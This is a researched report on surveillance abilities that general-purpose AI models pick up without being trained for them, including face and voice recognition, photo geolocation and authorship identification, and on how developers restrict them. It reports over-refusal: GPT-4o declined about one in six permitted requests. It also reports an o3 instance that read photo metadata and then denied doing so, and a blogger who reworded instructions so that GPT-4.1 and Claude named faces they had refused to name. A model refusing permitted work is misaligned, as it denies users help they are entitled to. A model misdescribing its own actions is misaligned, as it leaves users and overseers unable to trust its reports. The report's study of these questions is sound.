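# Surveillance abilities that general-purpose AI models acquire without being trained for them

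## What an incidental surveillance ability is and why training produces one

In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's general-purpose language model, 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The model saw one review at a time, without web search or a list of candidates, and correctly named the reviewer for 55% of the reviews. The conference had never published the reviews or revealed who wrote which, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

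General-purpose models are the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Their developers, the companies and laboratories that train and release them, want a single model that can write, program, describe pictures and answer questions. Some of these models can also recognise faces and voices, work out where someone took a photograph (geolocation), and identify the person behind an anonymous text or account (deanonymization). Such an ability is an incidental capability when nobody designed the training to produce it.

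### Three tests

An ability is incidental if it meets three conditions. The training objective, the quantity that training is designed to raise or lower, does not specify the task. Nobody collected labelled data to teach the task, such as faces labelled with names. And nobody rewarded the model for doing the task during the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores.

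CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, is a good case for the tests because its makers described its training in detail. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that they trained it on 400 million pictures from the internet, with the sole objective of matching each picture to its own caption. When later shown photographs of celebrities, the best version picked the right name 59.2% of the time from 100 choices and 43.3% of the time from 1,000. The objective does not mention identity, and the training involved no rewards of the kind the third test concerns.

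The data test gives a less clear result. To get a broad range of pictures, OpenAI searched for captions containing any of 500,000 queries, which included the titles of Wikipedia articles above a certain search volume. Many of those articles are about people, so although nobody assembled a face dataset, OpenAI did search for famous names, and it kept up to 20,000 pictures for each query. CLIP still passes on a fair reading because the queries were meant to add breadth, but it passes less easily than a model trained on a random sample of the web would.

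The reward test also has a borderline case. According to *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), rewards for verifiably correct answers can teach a model to retrieve more of the knowledge it has already stored. A developer who trains a model this way has not rewarded it for identifying strangers. The test as stated therefore allows such general rewards, even though recalling an obscure name is a large part of identifying a stranger.

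A system built for one surveillance task does not have an incidental ability, because it was designed to do that task. *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Clearview AI, which scraped billions of face images to build recognition software for customers such as the police. Another example is PIGEON, a research system for geolocation. *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (Jay, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) notes that PIGEON's makers withheld its training data and the model because of the ethical risks of public use. In that paper's comparison, a general model that could look around a street scene beat top-division players of GeoGuessr, a location-guessing game, after three guesses, but it did worse than PIGEON. CLIP, also a general model, did worse at recognising celebrities than Google's commercial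 recogniser.

Those general models date from 2024 and earlier, so the gap in quality may not last. Another difference is that the makers of PIGEON knew what they were building and could decide about its release beforehand, while the developer of a general model first has to find out that the ability exists. The two kinds of model also differ in who can use them. Radford and colleagues expected models like CLIP to allow niche kinds of surveillance for which no tool existed, and to lower the skill needed to set up such surveillance.

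An ability that began by accident can also stop being incidental. Suppose a developer notices that a model is good at working out where photographs were taken, and adds location tasks to the next round of training. The original model passed all three tests, but the next version fails at least one. People disagree about whether something like this happened with OpenAI's o3.

Outsiders usually cannot settle such disputes, because developers keep their training data and rewards secret. Desai and colleagues could not search the text used to train the models they tested, so they counted names in an open collection instead. Developers publish system cards, documents that report a model's tested abilities, risks and safeguards, but these contain only what the developer chose to report. For most recent models, then, calling an ability "incidental" is a judgement based on incomplete evidence. The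 judgement is plausible largely because learning identification helps a model do better in ordinary training anyway.

### How captions and web text reward identification

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model makes predictions about huge amounts of data and the training algorithm adjusts its parameters after each batch to make the true answers more probable. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The loss, or penalty, for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true answer. With base-2 logarithms the loss is measured in bits, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit and a probability of 1 in 1,024 gives a loss of 10 bits.

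Take a news photograph whose caption ends in a person's name, and suppose a million names are equally likely.

- Predicting blind, the model gives the true name a probability of one in a million, which costs log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits.
- If the picture shows a football kit and that narrows the field to a thousand players, the cost falls to about 10 bits.
- If the model recognises the face well enough to leave two candidates, the cost is 1 bit.

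Recognising the face therefore reduces the loss on this one caption by about 19 bits. The word "the" earlier in the caption offers almost no room for improvement, because a model that already gives it a probability of 0.9 has a loss of only 0.15 bits on it. Once a model has learned grammar and common phrases, much of the remaining loss comes from names, dates and places, and training strengthens whatever internal features reduce it. No one has to tell the model to look at faces, because the face is the part of the picture that carries the information needed to predict the name.

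CLIP learned from a slightly different task. It received 32,768 pictures and their captions at a time and had to match each picture to its caption. Treating every caption as equally likely gives a loss of 15 bits per picture. Recognising a lectern and a suit rules out most of the wrong captions. But if the batch contains several men in suits at lecterns, their captions may differ in little except the names, and the model can then reduce its loss further only by telling the men apart.

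Hintersdorf and colleagues tested this explanation. They started with a public set of 2.8 million captioned pictures in which the compilers had replaced names with general words such as "actor". They then added pictures of 100 celebrities with the names left in the captions, kept another 100 celebrities out, and trained CLIP models on the result. With 75 pictures per person, the models linked more than 95% of the added people to their names and produced false matches for fewer than 2% of the others. They linked about two in three of the added people to their names with ten pictures per person, and about one in four with a single picture.

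The scoring was generous. The experimenters used 30 photographs of each person and 21 phrasings of the question, and they counted a success if, for any one phrasing, the model chose the right name out of 1,000 more often than any other name. Recognising someone from one snapshot is harder. The experiment is still very strong evidence that named captions alone produced the ability, because the training objective stayed the same throughout and no one added a face-recognition task.

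Training also pushes a model to recognise places, because captions often include the names of cities and districts, and architecture, plants and road markings help to predict those names. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* reports that staff who ran their own photographs through CLIP found it could often identify a picture as San Francisco, and sometimes the neighbourhood too. They looked inside the network for a unit that represented San Francisco but found none, and guessed that the information lies in some more complicated pattern across many units.

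If that guess is right, a developer cannot remove the ability by deleting part of the model. A common alternative is refusal training, which further trains the model to decline certain requests but leaves the ability in place.

For prose, the argument relies more on inference, because nobody has run the equivalent of the celebrity experiment on the large commercial models. Web pages attach names to writing through bylines, signatures, usernames, and replies that address the previous writer. A model can use the style and subject of a text to help predict a name that follows it, or use a name that comes first to help predict the text. Either way, the model lowers its loss by storing a connection between a person and that person's habits and interests. Authorship attribution, which means naming a writer from style and content, draws on this connection.

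### Why familiar people and places come first

The caption arithmetic also explains why a model learns to recognise public figures before private people. If recognising a person saves 19 bits per caption, recognising a politician who appears in 10,000 captions saves 190,000 bits, while recognising a private person who appears in three saves 57. Training also makes 10,000 adjustments towards recognising the politician and only three towards recognising the private person.

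In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how the accuracy of 34 image models on 4,029 concepts varied with how often each concept appeared in the training data. Accuracy rose by roughly the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in frequency. Most concepts were rare, and the models performed poorly on them.

Size matters as well as frequency. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 language models for scholarly references on 24 topics, some with millions of publications and some with fewer than 50, and checked whether the references existed and were accurate. Their formula for the quality of the answers is

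quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters in the model, S is the number of publications on the topic (a stand-in for how often it appears in training data), α, β and γ are fitted constants, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The two logarithms add up, so a bigger model can make up for a rarer topic. The formula accounts for 60% of the variation across 16 models of known size. References are not people, but if the same relation holds for people, each larger model should reach further down the list towards those with a modest presence online. Radford and colleagues predicted as much for faces in 2021.

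Models tend to learn frequently mentioned facts first, but they may also learn facts about obscure people. *LMEnt* (2025), a study of when language models learn facts during training, found that models forget some facts that occur more than a thousand times and learn some that occur fewer than ten.

Developers also get little warning that a model is acquiring such an ability. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens while training language models on up to 300 billion tokens. For a typical token, the loss stays high for a long time, drops sharply once the model has learned the pattern, and then levels off. Different tokens drop at different times, so the average loss declines smoothly. If names behave like other tokens, the loss on a particular name in a caption would stay near 20 bits and then fall quickly,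 while the average loss that engineers monitor would barely change. Developers therefore have to test a model to find out whether it has the ability. One way is red teaming, in which a developer asks people to look for harmful abilities or behaviour before or after release.

### What reasoning, cropping and search add

A quick test can miss what a model has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts, meaning they could complete the original passage, but they failed to answer questions about 25–33% of them when they had to respond at once. When models could write out their reasoning first, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not produce directly. Reasoning helped most with rare facts and with questions that reverse the order in which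 a fact is usually stated. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played its first concert but not which band played its first concert at that club. Identifying someone tends to require this harder direction, from a description to a name.

Reasoning can help a model answer factual questions even when there is nothing to deduce. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two causes in *Thinking to Recall*. Part of the gain comes from extra computation. When they replaced a model's reasoning with "Let me think" repeated many times, accuracy on one set of factual questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. The rest comes mostly from related facts that the model writes down as it reasons, which make the right answer easier to reach. But the model sometimes invents those facts, which makes a wrong final answer more likely.

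A single accuracy figure is a poor summary of a surveillance ability because wrong names matter. Precision is the share of the names given that are right, and recall is the share of all targets that the model names correctly. On recently published texts, Fable 5.2 was right 27% of the time when every answer counted. When Desai and colleagues kept only the quarter of answers in which the model reported at least 25% confidence, precision was 87%, and recall works out to about 22%. Someone trying to unmask a critic can therefore discard the unsure answers and still keep most of the correct ones.

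Tools can give a model information that it has not stored or has not properly seen. A model can crop and enlarge part of a photograph to read a shop sign that is illegible in the full image. It can also use more views of the same scene. When Jay and colleagues let models turn the camera in Google Street View, the average error of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by 30.6% over five guesses. A tool can also make a model's guesses less accurate. When they gave GPT-4o the results of a reverse image search, its average error rose by 85%, and it named the correct country only 4% of the time, down from 80%. They suspected that irrelevant results swamped the useful ones.

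Text search probably matters more for ordinary people. Much of their privacy is practical obscurity, meaning that finding and combining public facts about them takes too much effort. Training leaves much of this protection in place because a model learns little about someone who appears on three web pages, but a model with a search engine can read those pages. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) reports that, for factual questions in general, accuracy depends on how many relevant documents a model saw in training, and that giving the model documents to consult weakens that dependence.

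## Recognising faces and voices: CLIP, GPT-4V and GPT-4o

### CLIP's celebrity test

OpenAI knew in 2021 that CLIP could name celebrities because its researchers had tested for this. Radford and colleagues devoted a section of the CLIP paper to surveillance, explaining that they chose the subject for its effects on society, not out of enthusiasm for it. They wanted to see how useful a model trained on captioned web pictures would be for watching people.

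CLIP was of limited use on security camera footage. The experimenters took 515 frames from 12 video sequences and had CLIP choose the caption that fitted each scene from at least six options. It chose correctly for 91.8% of the frames. When they added a caption that was nearly right, such as one describing a red car in a car park where the car was white, accuracy fell to 51.1%. When they tested for small details, such as whether a person was standing in the corner, CLIP did about as well as random guessing.

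CLIP did better with faces. The test used about 8,000 photographs from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity pictures. CLIP chose from a list of names instead of captions, and its answer counted as correct when it ranked the right name first.

| Names on the list | Best version of CLIP | Blind guessing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 59.2% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 43.3% | 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 42.2% | 0.05% |

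CLIP's accuracy fell by 16 points when the list of names grew from 100 to 1,000, but by only one more point when it grew to 2,000. CLIP may have recognised some of these people reliably and others hardly at all. Extra names would then cause few new errors, because they would rarely affect the people it recognised reliably and it was already failing on the rest. If so, CLIP would still have recognised the first group from a much longer list, which someone would need to identify a person without a shortlist of suspects.

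Radford and colleagues also compared four versions of CLIP and guessed from the results that more powerful models would need fewer pictures of a person to learn the name. The comparison supports this only weakly, because with 1,000 names the four versions scored between 37.4% and 43.3%, and one of the larger ones did slightly worse than a smaller one. The averages may also hide differences between groups of people, since CelebA contains mostly lighter-skinned faces and the experimenters could not control for race, gender or age.

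They called the results "nontrivial, but not exceptional", and thought CLIP had little appeal for face recognition while better purpose-built systems were available. They concluded that if a model can learn names from captions alone, its developer has to check for such behaviour before putting it into a product. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021), an OpenAI follow-up five months later, repeated both the figures and the advice.

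### GPT-4V and the blind users of Be My Eyes

By 2023 that advice applied to an OpenAI product, GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts pictures as well as text. GPT-4V was trained to predict the next word on data that included web images, so its training rewarded connecting faces with names, much as CLIP's did. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it let only a small number of outsiders use the picture feature. One of them was Be My Eyes, a company whose app connects blind people with sighted volunteers. The two companies built Be My AI, which describes photographs that blind people take with their phones.

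The pilot started with nearly 200 testers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the group had grown to 16,000 by September and was requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day. Jonathan Mosen, a blind tester who heads an employment agency, used the app to work out which dispenser in a hotel bathroom held the shampoo (New York Times, July 2023, also carried by the Deccan Herald). Testers also repeatedly asked what people looked like: people they met, people in social media posts, and themselves.

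For a while the app gave Mosen this information. Then it stopped, with a message that it had obscured people's faces for privacy reasons. He was disappointed and felt he should have the same access to information as a sighted person.

Sandhini Agarwal, first author of *Evaluating CLIP*, told the newspaper that OpenAI had found the model could identify mainly public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page. It recognised Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but not other people who worked there. The frequency of names in captions would predict this pattern. Agarwal did not consider the ability "unexpected", given that the model had learned from pictures and text on the internet, so it had not taken OpenAI by surprise when the company held the feature back.

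OpenAI had several reasons to hold back facial recognition. Illinois and some European jurisdictions require consent before a company uses people's biometric information. The model also made mistakes, and Agarwal expected them to be worst for people who were almost famous. It might, for example, mistake one technology executive for another. OpenAI also worried that the model might make other judgements about a face, such as the person's gender or emotional state, and that bias in those judgements could do harm.

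Most of these reasons apply more strongly to naming people than to describing them. A model can tell a blind user whether a friend is smiling without knowing the friend's name. Obscuring faces prevented the model from doing either, and OpenAI accepted this part of the complaint. In September it reported that it was designing a way for Be My Eyes to describe faces without identifying anyone, and that it hoped to find a way "someday" to let blind people identify others as sighted people do.

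That hope is harder to meet than it sounds, because sighted people mostly recognise people they already know, while GPT-4V recognised people who were famous on the web. With the ability switched back on, Mosen could have learned that a picture showed Sam Altman, but not which of his colleagues had just walked in. To identify a colleague, the app would need to compare a new picture with photographs the user had supplied, which OpenAI had also trained GPT-4V to refuse to do.

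Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI and had access to the same technology, took a blunter approach. Some users who uploaded pictures to its Bing chatbot received a message that "privacy blur hides faces from Bing chat". Microsoft would not give technical details. If the blurring happened before the picture reached the model, as the message suggests, users could not get around it by rewording their question, and the model could not describe expressions either. Google's chatbot at the time, Bard, refused to comment on pictures of people and deleted them, as The Decoder reported in 2023, although the company's visual search tool, Google Lens, recognised a picture of Altman.

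### How OpenAI tested GPT-4V on faces

OpenAI tested identification on pictures of people with different degrees of fame. The celebrities came from CelebA and a second public dataset, and the politicians from a set of photographs of members of the US Congress. OpenAI used its own employees as the semi-private and private people. This avoided using pictures of strangers in those groups, but staff at a well-known AI company probably appear online more often than most people do.

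OpenAI tested the ability in two ways. In one test, the model was given a reference picture of a person and had to find that person among one or more other pictures. In the other, it had to name a prominent celebrity or politician from a single picture alone. After refusal training, the model declined more than 98% of identification requests, and its accuracy was 0%.

The second figure, a score of zero, means that the model had stopped answering, not that it had lost the ability to recognise people. OpenAI describes its accuracy tests as choices among five answers, so a model that guessed would be right about 20% of the time. The first figure means that the model still answered up to 2% of requests, or as many as 20 in every thousand, though none of those answers were correct in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI called the refusals "fairly broad but imperfect".

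GPT-4's refusals were broad. Understanding AI's *We need to talk about facial recognition* noted when image input launched in September 2023 that the public version would not name even famous people or say whether two pictures showed the same person. It also refused questions about age and race. OpenAI listed some of the resulting questions as unsettled, including whether a model should identify public figures such as Alan Turing and whether blind users should get special consideration. Turing died in 1954, so refusing to identify him seems to protect no one's privacy. OpenAI probably started with a rule against naming anyone because it is much easier to teach and check than a rule that depends on how public a person is.

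### GPT-4o and the voice

GPT-4o, released in 2024, raised the same problem for voices. Older voice assistants typically converted speech into a transcript, which doesn't preserve the sound of the speaker's voice, before passing it to a language model. GPT-4o processes text, pictures and audio in one neural network, so it has access to the voice itself.

More than 100 outside red teamers tested GPT-4o between March and June 2024, and person identification was among the subjects they covered. In rare cases during testing, the model replied in an imitation of the user's voice without being asked to. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) treats this as a risk of impersonation, and the company added a separate program that cuts off the audio when the model uses a voice that is not approved. The accident is also relevant to identification, because a model can only imitate a voice if it has captured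 much of what makes that voice distinctive.

OpenAI saw speaker identification as a privacy risk mainly for private people and for obscure recordings of public ones. It trained GPT-4o to identify people from the words in a recording but not from the voice. The model may name a speaker whom the words explicitly identify, and it may name the source of a famous quotation. When an unknown person reads out "four score and seven years ago", it should answer Abraham Lincoln, but when a celebrity says a random sentence, it should decline to say who is speaking.

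OpenAI measured how often the model did the right thing in each situation:

| Request | Early GPT-4o | Released GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Should refuse (identify a person by voice) | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Should comply (for example, name the source of a famous quotation) | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The card's text gives the improvements as 14 and 12 points, while the table implies 15 and 13, possibly because of rounding. Wrong answers to the voice requests fell from 17 in 100 to 2. The failure rate on permitted requests fell from 30 in 100 to 17, so the released model still refused about one in six requests that OpenAI wanted it to answer. This is over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because it resembles a forbidden one.

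A developer can always raise the first number by making a model refuse more often, but that would normally lower the second. Both rows improved, which suggests that GPT-4o learned something about the difference between words and voice rather than simply refusing more often.

The table doesn't measure how well GPT-4o can recognise a voice, because a model that declines to identify a speaker gets the same score whether or not it recognises them. For GPT-4V, OpenAI published accuracy as well as refusals. The tests may also be easier than real use, because OpenAI built many of its audio evaluations from synthetic speech, which it warned may not capture background noise or people talking over each other.

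GPT-4o was allowed to say more about other personal traits than GPT-4V, which refused requests about a person's race or age. GPT-4o was supposed to refuse questions about a speaker's intelligence, which nobody can determine from a recording, but to give hedged answers about accent, for instance that the person sounds British. It handled such requests correctly 84% of the time, up from 60% for the early version.

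### Naming, matching and searching

People use "face recognition" for three different jobs, and general models are not equally good at them.

- **Naming** a known face means going from one picture to a name. The model must already have stored a link between them, so it works for people who appear often in the training data.
- **Matching** means deciding whether two pictures show the same person. It requires no knowledge of who the person is, so it can work on anybody.
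- **Searching** means comparing one picture with a large collection of faces to find the same person elsewhere. It requires the collection.

CLIP was tested on naming, while OpenAI tested GPT-4V on both naming and matching. Several groups have since run the standard matching tests on newer models. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) tested open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, on 6,000 pairs of pictures from each of several datasets. In half the pairs, both pictures showed the same person, so guessing scores 50%. The table compares Qwen2-VL-7B, which had the best average score of the general models, with a specialised recogniser.

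| Kind of picture | Qwen2-VL-7B | Specialised system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web photographs | 93.3% | 99.8% |
| Very different head positions | 75.3% | 92.1% |
| Different ages | 72.0% | 95.5% |
| Thirty years apart | 66.0% | 98.3% |
| Balanced set of four ethnic groups | 67.8% | 98.4% |

The general model looks fairly close to the specialist on easy pictures, but it does much worse when the person has aged or turned away, which is when somebody would most want help. The specialist's score in the last row is probably inflated, because it was trained on the same collection of celebrity pictures that the test set came from. A second specialised system, trained on synthetic faces, scored 83.4% on that test, still 16 points above Qwen2-VL-7B. Many of the other general models scored about 50% on everything. Larger models were not reliably better. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL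 had a lower average than the 7-billion-parameter version.

The licences of the datasets prevented Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel from testing commercial models. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) includes one, Google's Gemini, which matched faces with 90.0% accuracy on average. The smaller open-weight models Gemma and Phi4 averaged 75.8% and 69.5%. Gemini's accuracy was 94.5% for pairs of Black women and for pairs of white men, but only 80.1% for pairs of Asian women.

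Models recognise faces better when they have more pictures of each person. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) averaged a model's scores over all the pictures of each person. On a dataset with about 20 pictures or video frames per person, Qwen2-VL-7B had an equal error rate of 8.5%, meaning that when its threshold was set to make the two error rates equal, it wrongly accepted 8.5% of non-matching faces and wrongly rejected 8.5% of matching ones. The models did worse on a dataset with fewer than four pictures per person, which the paper attributes to the number of pictures. FaceLLM reached 5.1% on the first dataset, but it had further training on faces, so its ability isn't incidental.

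*Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o and xAI's Grok-4 with AdaFace, a specialised face recogniser, on 2,000 image pairs of the same person and 2,000 of different people. Overall accuracy was 74.5% for GPT-4o, 58.6% for Grok-4 and 42.0% for AdaFace. These figures don't show that chatbots have overtaken face recognisers. AdaFace got 1,679 of the same-person pairs right, which is almost exactly 42.0% of all 4,000 pairs, so it must have got every different-person pair wrong. That only makes sense if the experimenters chose those pairs because AdaFace fails on them.

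Grok-4 recognised 91.3% of the same-person pairs, against 80.7% for GPT-4o. But the totals imply that it correctly separated only about 26% of the different-person pairs, against 68% for GPT-4o. Grok-4 classified most of these difficult pairs as the same person, whether or not they were, so someone who used it to check a suspected match would usually get a confirmation even if the match was wrong. General models may be more useful as a second opinion. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel report that the same study improved recognition by combining them with specialised systems.

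Errors matter far more when searching for a face. If a model wrongly accepts 1% of the pairs that show different people, comparing one picture with a million faces will produce about 10,000 false matches, with the right face somewhere among them. A specialised system set to accept one wrong pair in 10,000 would return about 100 false matches. The number grows with the size of the collection, so a model that is accurate enough to compare two photographs can be useless for finding a stranger in a large one.

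Kashmir Hill, who wrote a book about Clearview AI, told Understanding AI that algorithms had become easy to get and that "what set Clearview apart is the database". Clearview claimed to have 30 billion images. One early source was the payment app Venmo, which for years publicly showed a live feed of its users' payments with their photographs. A general-purpose model cannot by itself do what Clearview does, because it has no such database and its parameters contain usable information about the faces of well-known people but not those of most others.

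### What current models do when asked

By 2025 the developers' models no longer responded alike when asked to identify people in photographs. That July, Max Woolf, who blogs as minimaxir (2025), sent the same photographs to six models. Shown a picture of Barack Obama, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 declined to help and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 described the scene without naming him. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash named him, as did models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. None of the six could name Woolf from a photograph that had been his public profile picture since 2018.

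Woolf then changed the wording of his instructions, and both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 named Obama, Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan. They had been able to recognise these famous faces all along, and had only been refusing to name them. The same change did not get either model to name Woolf. GPT-4.1 answered that it did not know, and Claude again described a young man in a grey jacket, so apparently they could not recognise an ordinary person's face even without the refusal. Woolf roughly estimated Gemini's accuracy on public figures at more than 90%. He worried that later models with laxer training might begin to name people who are not public figures.

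Anthropic's restriction has changed in form but not much in substance. In August 2024, Anthropic's chat product used standing instructions to tell Claude to respond as if "completely face blind" (Willison, 2024). If a user supplied a name, Claude could discuss that person but should not confirm that the name belonged to the face. A year later, Woolf found nothing about privacy in the standing instructions, and he used the models through a programming interface, where he supplied his own instructions. Claude still declined to identify faces, so the refusal had most likely become part of its training by then.

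Anthropic's *Vision*, the guide for its current models, says that customers cannot use Claude to name people in pictures and that Claude will refuse if they try. This wording confuses inability with refusal. Woolf's test distinguished the two by showing that Claude Sonnet 4 could name famous people but usually would not. The difference matters to a blind user because the next model might overcome an inability, whereas a policy changes only if Anthropic changes it.

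A June 2026 version of OpenAI's usage rules deals more with searching for people than with naming them. It prohibits customers from using OpenAI's services for face databases without the consent of the people in them, and for identifying people in public spaces in real time by their bodies or faces. In these uses, the customer would supply the face collection or camera that the model lacks.

OpenAI's models have been inconsistent about matching faces. In the comparison with Grok-4, GPT-4o answered thousands of questions about whether two faces belonged to the same person. But *MMPB* (2025), which tests whether models can learn about a particular user's people and possessions, found that GPT-4o answered "Unknown" when given a reference photograph of a person and asked whether that person was in another picture. Asked why, it cited its developer's safety rules, not a lack of ability. A model's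 account of its own training is poor evidence of the cause, but the behaviour is clear. Be My AI would need this kind of matching to tell a blind user which friend is in a photograph.

Google has relaxed its limits the most. In 2023 Bard would not comment on any picture of a person, but two years later Gemini readily named public figures. In one of Woolf's tests it correctly named all four actors on a poster for a new *Fantastic Four* film, in order from left to right, although the studio had released the poster after Gemini's training data ended. Llama and Mistral gave names from the casts of earlier films. However, the poster showed which film it was for, and the studio had announced the cast a year before, so a model could have recalled the cast and matched the actors to their costumes instead of recognising their faces.

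Tests that use whole photographs have a general difficulty, which is that a model may name the person from the rest of the picture rather than the face. Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mandela-Bench*. They replaced the public figure's face in famous photographs with a synthetic face that belonged to no real person, then asked models who was in the picture. Kimi-K3, a recent open-weight model, still named the original person in 62.1% of its responses, and the highest rate for any model was 72.7%. Even when Kimi-K3 had rejected the new face as the wrong person after seeing it alone, it judged the full photograph to be authentic 63.6% of the time.

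Kimi-K3 can also name people without clues from the surrounding scene. Bao and colleagues used a public figure in their forgeries only if the model could first identify that person from a portrait with no scene around it. Because of this selection, the experiment doesn't measure how accurately the model recognises faces alone, but it shows that a current model can identify people both from their faces and from the scene around them.

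The same benchmark included GPT-5.6 and Gemini-3.8-Flash. When asked only whether a picture was authentic, Gemini identified the person or the factual error in 27.5% of the forgeries that showed the wrong people, and GPT-5.6 did so in 5.8%. OpenAI's stricter refusals may not explain the difference, because Kimi-K3 also scored 5.8% even though it readily named the people in portraits. A low score can just as well mean that a model relied on its memory of the photograph and didn't check the face.

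Developers' restrictions that cover only the face are weaker because a model can also identify people from the rest of a photograph. A face blur like the one Microsoft used for Bing would have left the podium, the crowd and the famous composition visible in these photographs, which were enough for Kimi-K3 to name a person who was no longer in the picture.

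## Locating photographs: OpenAI's o3 and its successors

### Before o3

When OpenAI released GPT-4V in September 2023, it was less concerned that the model could locate photographs than that it could recognise faces. It tested whether the model could name the city where photographs from public collections were taken, and reported that in most cases the model could not narrow the location any further. OpenAI recognised that geolocation could expose people who did not want to be found but, given this result, thought users were unlikely to find anyone's precise location "via the model alone". It published no accuracy figures for the test, and it gave a refusal rate for questions about people but not for questions about places.

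For ordinary street scenes, that judgement still held in February 2025, when Jay and colleagues published their benchmark. They chose cities of different sizes on every continent, picked a random point within 10 km of each, and downloaded a Google Street View picture facing a random direction. This gave them 1,602 pictures from 88 countries. Each model had to explain its reasoning and then give a country, a city and coordinates.

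| | Right country | Right city | Median error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 84.5% | 14.2% | 183 km |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 82.6% | 12.0% | 216 km |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 81.5% | 9.0% | 287 km |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 70.5% | 10.2% | 382 km |
| Volunteers | not given | not given | 3,737 km |

The volunteers were eight people, including the researchers, with little or no experience of GeoGuessr. The best models did far better than the volunteers but named the right city only about once in seven attempts. Some guesses were very far off, which raised o1's mean error to 681 km, compared with a median of 183 km. Signs and writing helped both models and people. Vegetation was harder to use, although GPT-4o did better with it than the volunteers.

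Street View pictures can contain clues that ordinary photographs lack. Willison (2025) describes some that GeoGuessr players enjoy, such as the large rifts in the sky that faulty image stitching has left in pictures of Senegal, Montenegro and Albania. A model that had learned such quirks would do better on this benchmark than on holiday pictures.

### How o3 worked on one photograph

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and within days users were posting its guesses about where photographs were taken. o3 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. As it does so, it can crop and enlarge a picture, run short programs and search the web.

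*Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining* (Willison, 2025) documents one full attempt by o3 to work out where a photograph was taken. Willison had taken it at an outdoor bar in El Granada, a small town on the Californian coast. It showed part of a road, a house with a white picket fence, two parked vehicles and some hills under a grey sky. o3 worked on it for almost seven minutes.

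o3 first wrote, mistakenly, that it could not see images and would have to rely on metadata, the information that a camera stores in the picture file. It then described the scene anyway. It guessed from the poppies, the olive tree and the pastel houses that the scene was on the central coast of California, and named a few towns there as candidates. To test this, it picked out a number plate, which was too small to read, and wrote a short program to crop and enlarge it. It decided that the plate matched California's standard design. It went on like this through about 25 crops, comparing each with its earlier observations.

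Willison suspected that the model receives whole pictures at quite a low resolution, so an enlarged crop would give it detail it had not yet received. He doubted that it needed 25 crops.

o3's answer was Cambria, about 320 km from the right place. It added that if this was wrong, its next guess would be Half Moon Bay or El Granada, which was correct.

Willison later found that ChatGPT gives o3 the user's rough location, which in his case was Half Moon Bay, so the model may have got the name in its second guess without help from the photograph. He therefore tried pictures he had taken thousands of miles away, in rural Madagascar and Buenos Aires, and used screenshots of them to remove the metadata. o3 again gave convincing answers.

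The example also shows a limit of the method. The license plate suggests California, the plants and sky suggest its coast, and the houses and hills suggest a small town. But many towns along that coast have the same plants, houses and hills, so more crops of the same scene will not show which town it is. To identify the town, the model needs a detail found in only one of them, such as a shop's name, which it can look up on the web.

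The model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to how it reached its answer. When Kelsey Piper, a journalist, gave o3 a photograph of a beach, it correctly named Marina State Beach in Monterey. Its reasons included the colour and grain of the sand, though it said these matched many Californian beaches. Jay and colleagues warn that a model may use parts of a picture that its explanation never mentions.

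### A match, six hard photographs and the readers' replies

Sam Patterson, a GeoGuessr player ranked just below the game's top division, played five rounds against o3. Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player* reports that the model got all five countries right and twice guessed within a few hundred metres of the correct location. Willison's *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* adds that o3 made the better guess in only two rounds, but narrowly won on points because it was so much closer in those two.

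Patterson also tested whether o3 was just reading GPS coordinates from the file by inserting false ones and reminding the model to check them. o3 found that they pointed to a suburb of Bangkok and rejected them because the picture showed coffee-growing country in the Andes. So o3 did not need metadata to place that picture, but it may still use genuine metadata when it is available. Willison mentions a user who caught o3 reading the metadata and then denying it. Critics of the match had a stronger objection to o3's use of web search in two of the five rounds. Patterson replied that the searches had made a difference in only one.

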